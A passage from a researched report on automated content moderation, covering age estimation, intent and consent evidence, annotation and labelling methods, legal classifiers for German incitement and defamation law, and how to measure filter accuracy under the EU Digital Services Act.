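Halving the average error nearly eliminates mistakes about 14-year-olds but only slightly reduces mistakes about people aged 17½. For someone a week short of 18, either program would do barely better than chance. Halving the error also helps little just above 18, where the less accurate program would classify 42% of people aged 18½ as minors and the more accurate one 34%.

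Challenge 25 deals with this by setting the threshold above the legal limit. If errors followed a bell curve, a program with Regula's average error would pass about 0.3% of people aged 17½. Regula's program passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds, so very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Raising the threshold to 28 cut that share to 0.5%.

A higher threshold requires many more adults to prove their age. With a threshold of 25, Regula's program would challenge 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. Shoppers can show identity cards, but a platform usually cannot ask the person in an uploaded image for one, so a filter with that threshold would treat nearly every sexual image of an 18-year-old as an image of a child. A site that bans all nudity might accept these errors because it would remove the images anyway, but the filter's results would be a poor basis for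 reporting people to the police.

### Intent and stated context

A chatbot filter often has to infer what a user wants from a single message. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 prompts, to study the hardest messages. They trained three models on part of an existing collection of prompts, used them to score the rest, and kept prompts whose average harm score was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then described in one sentence what each user was trying to get, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful".

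After the researchers reduced the four ratings to two, safe and harmful, the students' agreement with each other was 0.55 (kappa) on the 225 prompts that more than one student had rated. The students disagreed with the collection's original labels on 27.5% of the prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary messages, because the researchers had deliberately left out easy prompts.

The students were told to infer intent from the text of the prompt alone. A prompt requesting an insult for someone with a hairy back was annotated as an attempt to find ways to insult someone and rated completely harmful, although a comedian might type the same words. Nobody asked the users what they had meant, so the AIMS descriptions record how a careful reader interprets a message, and the kappa of 0.55 applies to harm ratings based on those interpretations.

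Ferrao and colleagues tested whether a classifier improves if it states the intent before giving a label. They scored classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. A small language model scored 0.668 on validation data when trained to produce only a label, and 0.750 when trained to write the intent first.

They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train two versions that both stated an intent. One earned rewards for correct labels in the required format and averaged 0.818 on five outside test sets. The other also had to describe the intent in a way that matched a student's description, and averaged 0.836. The 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847), so the second gain is less certain than the first. Another model judged whether the descriptions matched. In a separate check of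 a similar task, that model agreed with a human expert on 74% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other on 80%.

Many of the corrected mistakes were misreadings of the message. The simpler version had accepted a fictional cover story or reacted to an alarming word in a harmless request, and intent-aware training reduced both kinds of error. But the test labels are also based on message content, so a higher score does not show that the model detects what users plan to do. A classifier that sees only the message must give the same score to a poisoner and a crime novelist who send identical text, which causes the irreducible error described earlier.

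More context could separate the two users. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) measured how context affects people's judgements. They wrote a safe and an unsafe context for each of 450 requests in 45 categories. They based the contexts on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who is involved and what the setting allows. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a statistically significant effect on their judgements (p < 0.0001), but the p-value does not show how large the effect was.

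The effect varied with the kind of request. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reuses the data, leaves out four of the categories. People judged every request about crimes against children unsafe, whatever the context. Context also made no significant difference to judgements about evading the police, promoting social stereotypes, or generating explicit content that is not sexual. For these categories, a developer loses little by ignoring what users say about themselves.

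Context can also reveal a danger that the text does not show. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots' personal advice on subjects such as health and money. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the answers 3 out of 7 for safety, while those without this information rated the same answers 5.

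Seven language models, all from 2024 or earlier, matched the majority human judgement on 78% to 89% of items, according to the *CASE-Bench* page from Stanford AIMS Lab (unrelated to the AIMS dataset). The test supplied the context, and nobody had a reason to lie about it. In a real conversation, the user supplies the context. Anyone could fool a filter that accepted every claim to be a nurse or a police officer by making one, but ignoring all such claims would mean refusing some real nurses. CASE-Bench therefore shows that accurate context would be valuable, but not how a filter could get it.

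### Why images say little about consent

A woman may post an intimate photograph of herself, and a former partner may later post the same file without asking her. An image classifier gives both uploads the same score because the pixels are identical. A woman may also agree to sex, to being photographed and to one person keeping the photograph, without agreeing to anyone else seeing it.

Some images contain evidence that consent was missing. The coders in Kloess and colleagues' study noticed expressions of distress and pictures apparently taken in secret. But they found smiles hard to interpret, because the person might have been told to smile, and they often could not tell how the photographer knew the person shown. Their images were of suspected child abuse, where a child's apparent consent would be no defence, but the same difficulties arise with adults. A classifier might therefore learn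 to recognise some clearly non-consensual images, but the absence of such signs would be almost no evidence that the person consented.

Evidence of consent has to come from outside the image. The person shown can say whether they agreed, and a commercial producer may hold a signed release. A caption in which the uploader boasts of revenge is evidence against consent, but the uploader could easily leave it out.

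### Ways to obtain the missing fact

A platform can seek outside evidence in several ways. Each relies on someone who may be mistaken or lying, and who is harmed by errors depends on the method.

| Method | Fact it can help with | Who can supply false information | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from the person shown | Consent, and sometimes age | An impostor, or a person who did agree | Uploaders of lawful images; victims who do not know that an image is online |
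| Account history | Intent | A user who opens, buys or hijacks an account | New users; users whose past misleads the platform |
| Age prediction | The user's age | A minor who imitates an adult or borrows an account | Adults treated as minors; minors treated as adults |
| Matching against verified images | Age, or an earlier finding that an image is unlawful | A person who submits or wrongly verifies an image | Anyone who shares a wrongly listed image; victims in images not on the list |

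A notice from the person shown is the most direct evidence about consent, because that person knows whether they agreed. Laws that require fast removal after a notice do so at the risk of removing content over false claims. Notices are much less useful for judging intent, since the target of a threatening post usually knows no more than the platform about whether its author was joking.

An account's history gives a platform some evidence of intent. A remark that could be a joke looks less like one after months of abuse aimed at the same person. But someone who plans to break the law can open a new account, and a genuine newcomer may look just as suspicious. History can also mislead when someone who has broken the rules before posts something harmless. Using account history means keeping and analysing records of everyone's behaviour, including the many users who never break the law.

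Age prediction estimates the age of the person using a service, so it cannot show the age of someone in an uploaded picture. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to estimate from people's use of ChatGPT whether they are under 18. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the settings for minors. This makes minors less likely to see unsuitable material, but adults who are given these settings must prove their age to remove them.

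The announcement gave no error rates. To judge such a system, outsiders would need to know at least the share of minors it treats as adults and the share of adults it treats as minors, preferably with separate figures for users close to 18. If 5% of a million users are minors, and a system misses 10% of them and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults, it would treat 5,000 minors as adults and 47,500 adults as minors. Slightly more than half of the people it restricted would be adults.

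Proving their age is harder for some people than for others. *The Use of Age Assessment in the Context of Child Migration* notes that many young migrants have no papers and that papers get lost. A system that asks for papers whenever it is unsure of a user's age would leave adults without them on the settings for minors.

Matching needs no new judgement about age or consent, because the software only checks whether an upload is a copy of a listed image. The reliability of a match depends on how the image got onto the list. If investigators have identified the child, the listing may be based on a known date of birth. But Kloess and colleagues report that in many cases the police have not identified the victims, and an analyst has to estimate their ages before adding new images to the UK's police database. Every later match then relies on that estimate. Requiring several analysts to agree would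 reduce wrongly listed images but also exclude more images of older teenagers.

None of these methods works for a new image of a 17-year-old who does not know the image exists. She cannot send a notice, no list contains the image, and the uploader's history does not show her age. The platform has to judge her age from her appearance alone, as did the doctors whom Cattaneo and colleagues tested.

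## Experiments on labelling and training

Most experiments on labelling and training concern vague standards, because labelling cannot settle unknown facts such as the date of birth of a person in a photograph. Developers have to decide what to ask annotators, how detailed to make the instructions, and what to do when annotators disagree. They can also skip most of the labelling by giving a language model the legal text and asking it to judge each item.

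### Asking about facts or about violations

A developer might hope to avoid vagueness by asking annotators only about facts and having software apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with four invented rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. The researchers collected 2,000 images or text snippets for each rule and paid online workers to label them.

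For each item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If a person saw at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the item broke the rule. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

The two methods should give the same result, because a violation depends only on the features. But under all four rules, the answers from people asked only about features implied more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was larger for doubtful items. For example, the two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people had disagreed about most.

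The researchers ruled out several explanations for the gap. It remained when they told people the purpose of the questions about features, for example to find clothes suitable for an office. It made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after ticking the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

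The formula for weighing errors in the theory section shows how that could work. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a dog counts as "large". If asked only about size, she may treat both mistakes as equally bad and say yes. If asked whether the dog breaks the rule, she may think a wrongful ban is four times as bad as a missed violation. She would then need to be 80% sure, so she says no. If annotators do reason like this, their verdicts already reflect a preference for avoiding wrongful bans, and a developer who trains on those verdicts and then sets a high threshold to protect lawful speech applies that preference twice.

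The gap also appeared in classifiers when the researchers trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives under all four rules. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to direct verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although results on the comments were noisy.

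The test treats lay people's direct verdicts as correct. This makes sense for a forum that wants to reproduce its members' judgements, but less sense for a criminal offence, where a court has to find every element proved before it can convict.

### Splitting an offence into elements

Researchers who study German incitement law label each element of the offence separately, which Balagopalan and colleagues warn against. But the rules Balagopalan and colleagues invented needed only one of three features for a violation, whereas incitement needs all of its elements. Suppose annotators get each of three elements wrong 10% of the time, independently. If any one element is enough for a violation, 27% of items that contain none of them will be wrongly labelled as violations. If all three are necessary, 27% of items that contain all of them will be wrongly labelled as non-violations.

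Random mistakes about elements therefore tend to cause false positives under an "any of these" rule and false negatives under an "all of these" rule. A general tendency to mark elements as present would lead to more posts being labelled as violations under both rules. Balagopalan and colleagues found that tendency for 11 of their 12 features, so element-by-element labels for incitement could also be too harsh. The German studies can't confirm or rule this out, because they did not compare labels built from elements with direct verdicts on the same posts.

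Zufall and colleagues tested how splitting a legal standard into its elements affects a classifier. A single model trained to predict directly whether a post was punishable had a precision of 69% and a recall of 28%. Separate models for the elements, combined by a decision tree, had a precision of 41% and a recall of 43%. F1 hardly changed (0.39 for the single model and 0.42 for the combined ones). The models that looked for a group, for a legally protected characteristic and for incitement to violence scored between 0.71 and 0.83, but the model for incitement to hatred scored 0.11 at best. Human annotators had also agreed least about that element.

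A newer paper, *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), found a much larger benefit. It used a tree for section 130(1) of the German criminal code with three required elements: an attack, a protected target, and a manner likely to disturb the public peace. Language models answered a narrow yes-or-no question about each element, with short notes from case law and legal commentaries, and ordinary software combined the answers. For comparison, the same models received the whole statute, the definitions and the logic in one prompt and reasoned to a verdict. The table shows results for 868 of Zufall and colleagues' posts on which both lay annotators had agreed.

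| Language model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | One prompt: precision | One prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 89% | 49% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% | 34% | 99% |
| o1 | 80% | 82% | 36% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | 91% | 37% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 50% | 37% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 14% | 29% | 100% |

With a single prompt, most of the models flagged nearly every punishable post, but also many that were merely offensive. Some also flagged Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers. The decision tree made the models more selective, but it made GPT-5 mini far too selective. When a tree requires every element, one mistaken "no" clears the post.

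The comparison gives the tree an advantage, because Zufall and colleagues derived their "punishable" labels from element labels by a similar procedure. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o found eight of the nine punishable posts with the tree and wrongly flagged five others. With a single prompt, it found all nine and wrongly flagged 22. That supports the main finding, but nine posts are too few to measure recall well. The author works for the company that develops the method.

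A decision tree fixes how the answers combine but doesn't make the vague elements more precise. One post in the dataset demands that ethnic Germans be wiped out and replaced. Von Cossel argues that it calls for violence against a protected group but is not punishable, because a demographic majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion and the post is therefore unlikely to disturb the public peace. Zufall and colleagues' scheme has no public-peace condition, so it could count the same post as punishable.

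A developer could check for the effect that Balagopalan and colleagues found by giving the same few hundred posts to two groups of qualified annotators, asking one group about the elements and the other for a verdict. A large gap between the two groups' results would mean that the instructions, the tree or the annotators' caution was changing the category.

### Writing the standard down

The right instructions also depend on what the developer wants to learn. In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished two approaches to annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one belief that the developer has written down, and disagreement is a sign of unclear instructions or careless work. Surveying what local people find patently offensive is descriptive, while labelling posts under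 a company's moderation policy is prescriptive. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that a developer using either approach can still ask annotators only what a post contains, not whether it breaks a rule.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, use an extreme form of the prescriptive approach. They wrote a long document for each category with the help of AI. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and includes worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. Several language models then use the document to label the same conversations. Where they disagree, AI traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a correction, and a person decides whether to accept it.

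The researchers compared three human annotators with three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on 392 test conversations. All six read the same documents.

| Category | Conversations that split the three people | Conversations that split the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The document also reduced disagreement between the models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in one of every 1,000 when given the full document. Such a low rate is partly to be expected, because the company's own system flags only about nine conversations in 1,000 as possible harassment.

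Some of the human disagreements show how people depart from a document that they have in front of them:

- Only one of four annotators counted a request for help with downloading a copyrighted film as nonviolent crime, although the document lists piracy. The test set contained about 100 similar requests.
- Two of four counted a request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs as harassment. The other two probably filed it under hate speech instead, although a conversation could belong to both categories.
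- Two of four counted a request for a bomb threat as harassment, although the document requires an identifiable target and the request had none.
- One of four counted an article playing down the death toll of the Armenian genocide as hate speech. The document had no ruling on genocide denial.

The copyright requests probably explain much of the difference for nonviolent crime. Three annotators relied on their own sense of what a crime is, while the models used the document. The models were right for Cisco's purposes, because the company can define its categories as it likes. Neither the annotators' intuition nor the company's document can settle whether a private download is legally a crime, because that depends on the country.

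The first version of the harassment document is the clearest example of how consistent labels can be wrong. It excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65% of the conversations that people considered harassment. All four annotators saw harassment in 23 of the missed conversations. Most of the misses were requests to fabricate defamatory stories about named politicians. Models could have followed that version perfectly and agreed with each other every time, yet still missed all 23. After revisions, the labels still missed 48%.

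When the models do disagree, it is often about the user's intent. Each model cites a different passage of the document, and a person can resolve the disagreement only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. Berlin and Swanda tried to settle this by stating in each document how cautious to be, but the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" caution differently. Even a longer document that specifies what annotators should assume about users cannot establish what a particular user meant.

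### Training on disagreement

Suppose 60% of people find a certain kind of joke hateful. Developers usually label each joke by majority vote and train the classifier on the results. With three annotators per joke, about 65% of these jokes are labelled hateful. With 25 annotators the share is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. A well-trained classifier learns that share, so its score for such a joke rises towards 1 as the developer adds annotators, even though the proportion of people who find the joke hateful is still 60%.

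Soft labels avoid this. The developer trains on the share of annotators who chose each answer, so a joke that two of three people found hateful gets a label of 0.67 instead of 1. The log loss from the start of the report still works, because it is lowest when the score equals the label. Over many jokes, the score settles at 0.6 however many annotators there are, and the developer can choose a threshold later.

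*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish filter that was built in this way and is now in use. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings for each text. The larger version of the filter did worst on hate, out of five categories, with an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.92 for sexual content. To calculate F1, the researchers had to turn the shares back into yes-or-no labels, with a threshold of 60%. They did not train a version on majority labels, so their results show that soft labels are practical but not that they work better.

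A soft label records how many annotators said yes but not which ones. To keep that information, a developer can give the classifier a separate output for each annotator. One shared model reads the text, and each output is trained on one annotator's labels. The developer can then average the outputs or use one of them to predict how a particular annotator would label a text.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared the three methods in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They used HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three online workers as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained the same small language model, BERT, with each method, and averaged the outputs of 106 annotators for the last method.

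| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy when annotators disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45% | 46% | 25% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In 43% of the disputed posts, all three annotators thought the post was at least offensive and disagreed only about whether it was hateful. Annotators who chose different labels for a post often highlighted the same words to justify them, which suggests that they had read it carefully but applied different thresholds.

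Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method recovers the information that majority voting discards, and that developers should change the annotation instead, for example by using a scale from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because the researchers scored all three models against the majority label. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful. If three annotators split two to one on it, there is a 60% chance that the majority chose "hateful". A model that predicted public opinion perfectly would therefore match the majority label on only 60% of such posts, which is about what the models achieved. The confidence figures are more informative. Soft labels and separate outputs lowered the models' confidence on posts where people disagreed, and a developer could use that to send those posts to a human.

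Averaging the outputs also gives every annotator equal weight, which is close to holding a vote again. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer decides how much weight each group gets:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator would label any post.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as half lawyers and half members of the group that a joke mocks.
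3. Predict how those jurors would vote, and combine the votes.

Take the joke from the theory section, which a panel of lawyers scored at 0.4 and a panel from the mocked group at 0.8. If the mocked group has a share *w* of the seats, the jury's score is

0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.4 + 0.4*w*

With a threshold of 0.7, the system removes the joke only if the mocked group holds more than three quarters of the seats. Anyone can see and dispute that number, whereas nobody chooses the make-up of an ordinary annotation workforce so openly. The method needs annotators from every group that might sit on a jury, and a record of which groups they belong to. HateXplain has no such record, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not test the method.

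### Personal filters and legal limits

Separate outputs also allow each user to have a personal filter. Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization up to a Point*, tested whether such filters would let through illegal hate speech. They trained a model with one output per annotator on social media posts rated for toxicity, and treated each annotator as a user. This model matched individual users' ratings better than a model trained on majority labels (F1 of 0.75 against 0.69). They tested both models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts that includes obvious hate speech, such as threats to shoot Muslims, and harmless texts that look similar.

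The majority model caught 94% of the hateful texts and the personal filters caught 84% on average. For 155 "extreme" users, who usually saw nothing hateful in posts that most people found hateful, the personal filters caught only 42%, and the worst of these filters let everything through.

The researchers then added a language model with the EU's legal definition of hate speech in its instructions. When the model's confidence that a text was illegal reached a set threshold, its decision replaced the personal filter's. With a threshold of 95 out of 100, the extreme users' average F1 on HateCheck rose by more than 30 percentage points. Agreement with users' own ratings changed by less than 1% overall, though it fell slightly for the extreme users.

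The experiment is good evidence that a legal limit can coexist with personal filters when cases are clear. Moscato and colleagues chose HateCheck because its cases leave no room for disagreement, so the experiment does not show how the override would treat posts that divide lawyers. On those posts, a confident answer from a language model would replace the user's preference with a guess about the law. Lawyers had also not labelled HateCheck, and it includes attacks on women and disabled people, whom the EU definition does not mention.

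### Models that read the policy at run time

A conventional classifier learns one category, and its developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. Some newer models read a policy together with each item, so the developer can change the category by editing the policy's text. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small language model to do this. They wrote strict and lenient versions of policies on subjects such as hate speech and drug sales, and labelled the same posts under each version. A post could break one policy and comply with another, so the model could not succeed by learning what hateful posts usually look like.

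The labels were only useful for this if the policies were clear. To check each policy's clarity, the researchers had a language model reword it, and an automated system labelled posts under both wordings. People reviewed the posts whose labels differed and clarified the policy until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. In the developers' own tests, CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o, but CoPE scored only 0.73 on harassment.

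CoPE's developers deliberately left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what the author intended, and they say the method may not suit highly subjective categories. A policy that repeated the legal definition of incitement to hatred would probably fail their clarity test, and a defamation policy would require knowing whether a claim is true. CoPE's high scores therefore apply to rules that someone has already extracted from a standard.

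OpenAI has released two models of the same type. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger one was right under every policy for 46% of test items, compared with 43% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The test is hard because one wrong answer fails the whole item. For example, a model that was right 92.5% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score about 46%. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the models are too slow and costly to run on everything. It uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal version should examine.

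### Giving a model the statute

Experiments with German law have produced mixed results on how much legal text to give a model. In 2025 Florian Ludwig and colleagues gave language models different amounts of information about incitement to hatred, from the title of the offence to the statute and a list of questions about its elements. The models did better with the more abstract information, but they barely matched lay people who used the annotation scheme and did much worse than legal experts.

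Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, found the opposite for insult and defamation. They tested four models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of them criminally relevant. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for criminally relevant tweets and for the rest.

| What the model received | Average of four models | Gemma-4 26B, the best of them |
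|---|---|---|
| Section numbers and titles | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| A description of the offences | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Six legal questions in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Six legal questions in separate prompts | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The offences, tweets and models all differ from those in Ludwig and colleagues' test, which used only 150 posts, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Von Cossel's results fit both, since adding the statute and definitions to a single prompt did not reliably help, but asking about each element separately did. Making a model answer each legal question in turn seems to matter more than giving it more legal text, though the best model in the table is an exception.

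None of these systems could decide cases on its own. With its best prompt, Gemma-4 26B caught 74% of the criminal tweets, but fewer than half of the tweets it flagged were criminal. Gnadt and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on about 2,400 labelled tweets. Its macro F1 was similar to Gemma's (0.74 against 0.73), but it caught only 43% of the criminal tweets, and 70% of the tweets it flagged were criminal. The researchers recommend the prompted models for choosing which posts a person should review, where missing a post matters more than flagging too many.

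Defamation also involves a fact that the tweet doesn't show. The six questions cover whether a tweet is a factual claim or an opinion. If it is a factual claim, the analysis stops there, because a court would have to hear evidence on whether the claim is true. German prosecutors also usually need a request from the victim before they can act on these offences. More legal text would not provide the evidence or the victim's request.

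### Giving a model precedents

Judges also rely on earlier decisions, and *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether annotators and language models can do the same. They predicted whether three Reddit communities would remove a comment, and how toxic two demographic groups would find a post. Software found past cases with similar wording, and the annotator or model marked which of them were true precedents for the new case. The decisions in those precedents determined the outcome. For comparison, other annotators and models worked from written guidelines.

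Precedents significantly improved accuracy for four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 points for language models. The improvement was significant only when the precedents were binding, not when annotators could look at them and then decide for themselves.

Gnadt and colleagues found much less benefit from choosing examples carefully. Labelled tweets in the prompt helped, but tweets similar to the one being classified helped hardly more than random ones. Careful choice may have mattered more in Chen and Zhang's study because a Reddit community's past decisions reveal unwritten norms that its guidelines leave out, and the study measured how well people and models predicted such decisions. The German prompts could include the legal test, and nothing required the model to follow the examples.

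For a legal standard, the precedents would have to be court rulings, or at least decisions by someone with legal authority, because a database of moderators' past decisions would preserve their habits, including any mistakes. A threat and a news report that quotes it can differ legally despite their similar wording, so in Chen and Zhang's method the annotator or model has to notice the difference when marking precedents.

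### Matching the method to the problem

Written specifications and precedents suit a vague standard when someone has the authority to make it more precise. A company can rule that genocide denial counts as hate speech under its own policy, and adding that ruling to the next version of the document will settle every similar case. With a statute, the document should separate what courts have decided from what the company has assumed, so that lawyers can check the assumptions. Splitting the offence into elements shows where the assumptions are. For incitement, most will concern hatred and the public peace, and few will concern whether religion is a protected characteristic.

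Soft labels suit a standard that refers to what a population thinks, provided the annotators come from that population. For patent offensiveness under the *Miller* test, the annotators would need to be adults from the place where the trial would happen. A soft label of 0.6 from internet volunteers accurately records the opinion of a different population. Soft labels do not suit the test's question about serious value, because the Supreme Court held that a work's value does not depend on majority approval.

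When people hold different values and the law does not say whose values count, jury learning is the most transparent method, because the developer has to state how much weight each group's judgments get. Personal filters avoid that choice by letting people choose what they see. However, they cannot be used to decide whether to delete a post for everyone or report its author to the police, because those decisions affect people who did not choose the filter.

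Majority voting hides whose values count, because the outcome depends on whoever accepted the annotation job and the resulting label looks like a fact. Agreement among language models applying a 300-line document can hide this too. The values are those of the people who approved the document, but a customer who sees only the agreement rate could mistake it for accuracy. Cisco's researchers have not published their documents, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders cannot see which rulings the models agreed on.

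## How to measure error when violations are rare and labels are disputed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate their filters are, but it does not define accuracy. Under Article 15(1)(e), all but micro and small companies must describe their automated moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must report every six months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, and platforms published their first reports using it in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The template makes figures easier to find and compare, but comparisons mean little if companies use different labels or test their filters on different kinds of posts.

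### What "accuracy" should mean

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report precision and recall. To show what is wrong with literal accuracy, they built a crude filter for 1.7 million comments from news sites. It removed every comment that contained one of ten keywords. These are the approximate results:

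| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 33,000 | 24,000 | 57,000 |
| Left up | 67,000 | 1,576,000 | 1,643,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,700,000 |

The filter made the right decision on nearly 95% of the comments, but a filter that removed nothing would have been right on 94%. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic.

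The legal argument starts from the purpose of the reporting duty, which is to let people see how automated moderation affects fundamental rights. A false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, so precision reflects how well a filter respects that freedom. A false negative may leave an unlawful attack on a minority online, so recall reflects how well it protects people from discrimination. Wei and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act uses the word "accuracy". According to a footnote in expert guidelines that influenced the act, accuracy may not be the best measure, and false positives, false negatives or F1 may suit some systems better.

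A footnote in advisory guidelines is weak support. The argument from the law's purpose is much stronger, because a company could report 94% accuracy for a filter that flags nothing. But this is three scholars' reading of the law, and under the draft template they examined, companies would report only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate".

The false positive rate, not precision, shows how likely a lawful speaker is to lose a post. The keyword filter removed only 1.5% of the harmless comments, although its precision was 58%. Readers can calculate both measures if a company publishes all four cells of the table.

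*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists several single measures that work better for rare categories, including balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the filter leaves alone. The keyword filter scores about 66%, but a filter that caught 98.5% of toxic comments and removed 67% of harmless ones would score the same. Wei and colleagues point out that F1 and accuracy don't show whether a platform removes too much or too little, and the same is true of other summary figures such as balanced accuracy.

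### Why recall costs more to measure than precision

A platform can estimate its filter's precision by having annotators check a random sample of flagged posts. Recall also depends on the unlawful posts that the filter missed, so the platform has to estimate what share of the unflagged posts are unlawful, and that share is usually tiny.

If the true share is *p* and annotators label *n* random posts, the estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For the estimate to be within 20% of *p* with 95% confidence, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.2*p*, which gives

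*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p* ≈ 96 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| True share | Random labels needed | Expected number of violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (the keyword filter's precision) | 70 | 40 |
| 10% | 860 | 86 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 96 |

Even for a rare category, annotators need to find about 96 violations. At one violation per 1,000 posts, they have to read about 96,000 posts. The legal experts who applied Greek, Italian and UK law to tweets took about seven hours to judge 100 of them. At that pace, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to label 96,000 posts.

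The platform can then calculate recall. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of a million posts, and 1,000 of those are unlawful. If 0.1% of the other 998,000 posts are also unlawful, the filter has missed 998 violations, and its recall is 50%. If the 0.1% estimate is off by 20% in either direction, recall could be anywhere between 45% and 56%.

The choice of posts changes how many labels are needed and what the recall figure means. For the Digital Services Act, Wei and colleagues suggest measuring recall on either everything visible on the platform or only the posts that users have reported as illegal. If 10% of reported posts are unlawful, about 860 labels are enough. But recall on reported posts leaves out violations that nobody reported, such as hateful posts in a group whose members all approve of them. Wei and colleagues think it may be better to measure recall by views than by posts on a service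 where most content is private.

### Stratified sampling

Random sampling wastes most of the annotators' time on posts that are obviously harmless. Wei and colleagues reduce the waste with stratified sampling, which divides the posts into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others:

1. Train a second classifier to score the posts that the filter left up.
2. Sort the posts by score and split them into groups of equal size, such as eight.
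3. Have people label a small pilot sample from each group, such as 50 posts.
4. Use the pilot results to estimate how much the labels vary within each group. They vary little where almost every post is harmless and more where violations are common.
5. Take more random posts from the groups with more variation and have people label them.
6. Calculate the share of violations in each group, and average the shares in proportion to the number of posts in each group.

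The weighting in the last step corrects for the extra labels in the high-scoring groups. The second classifier only affects which items people check for violations, so a poor one saves less labeling but does not bias the result.

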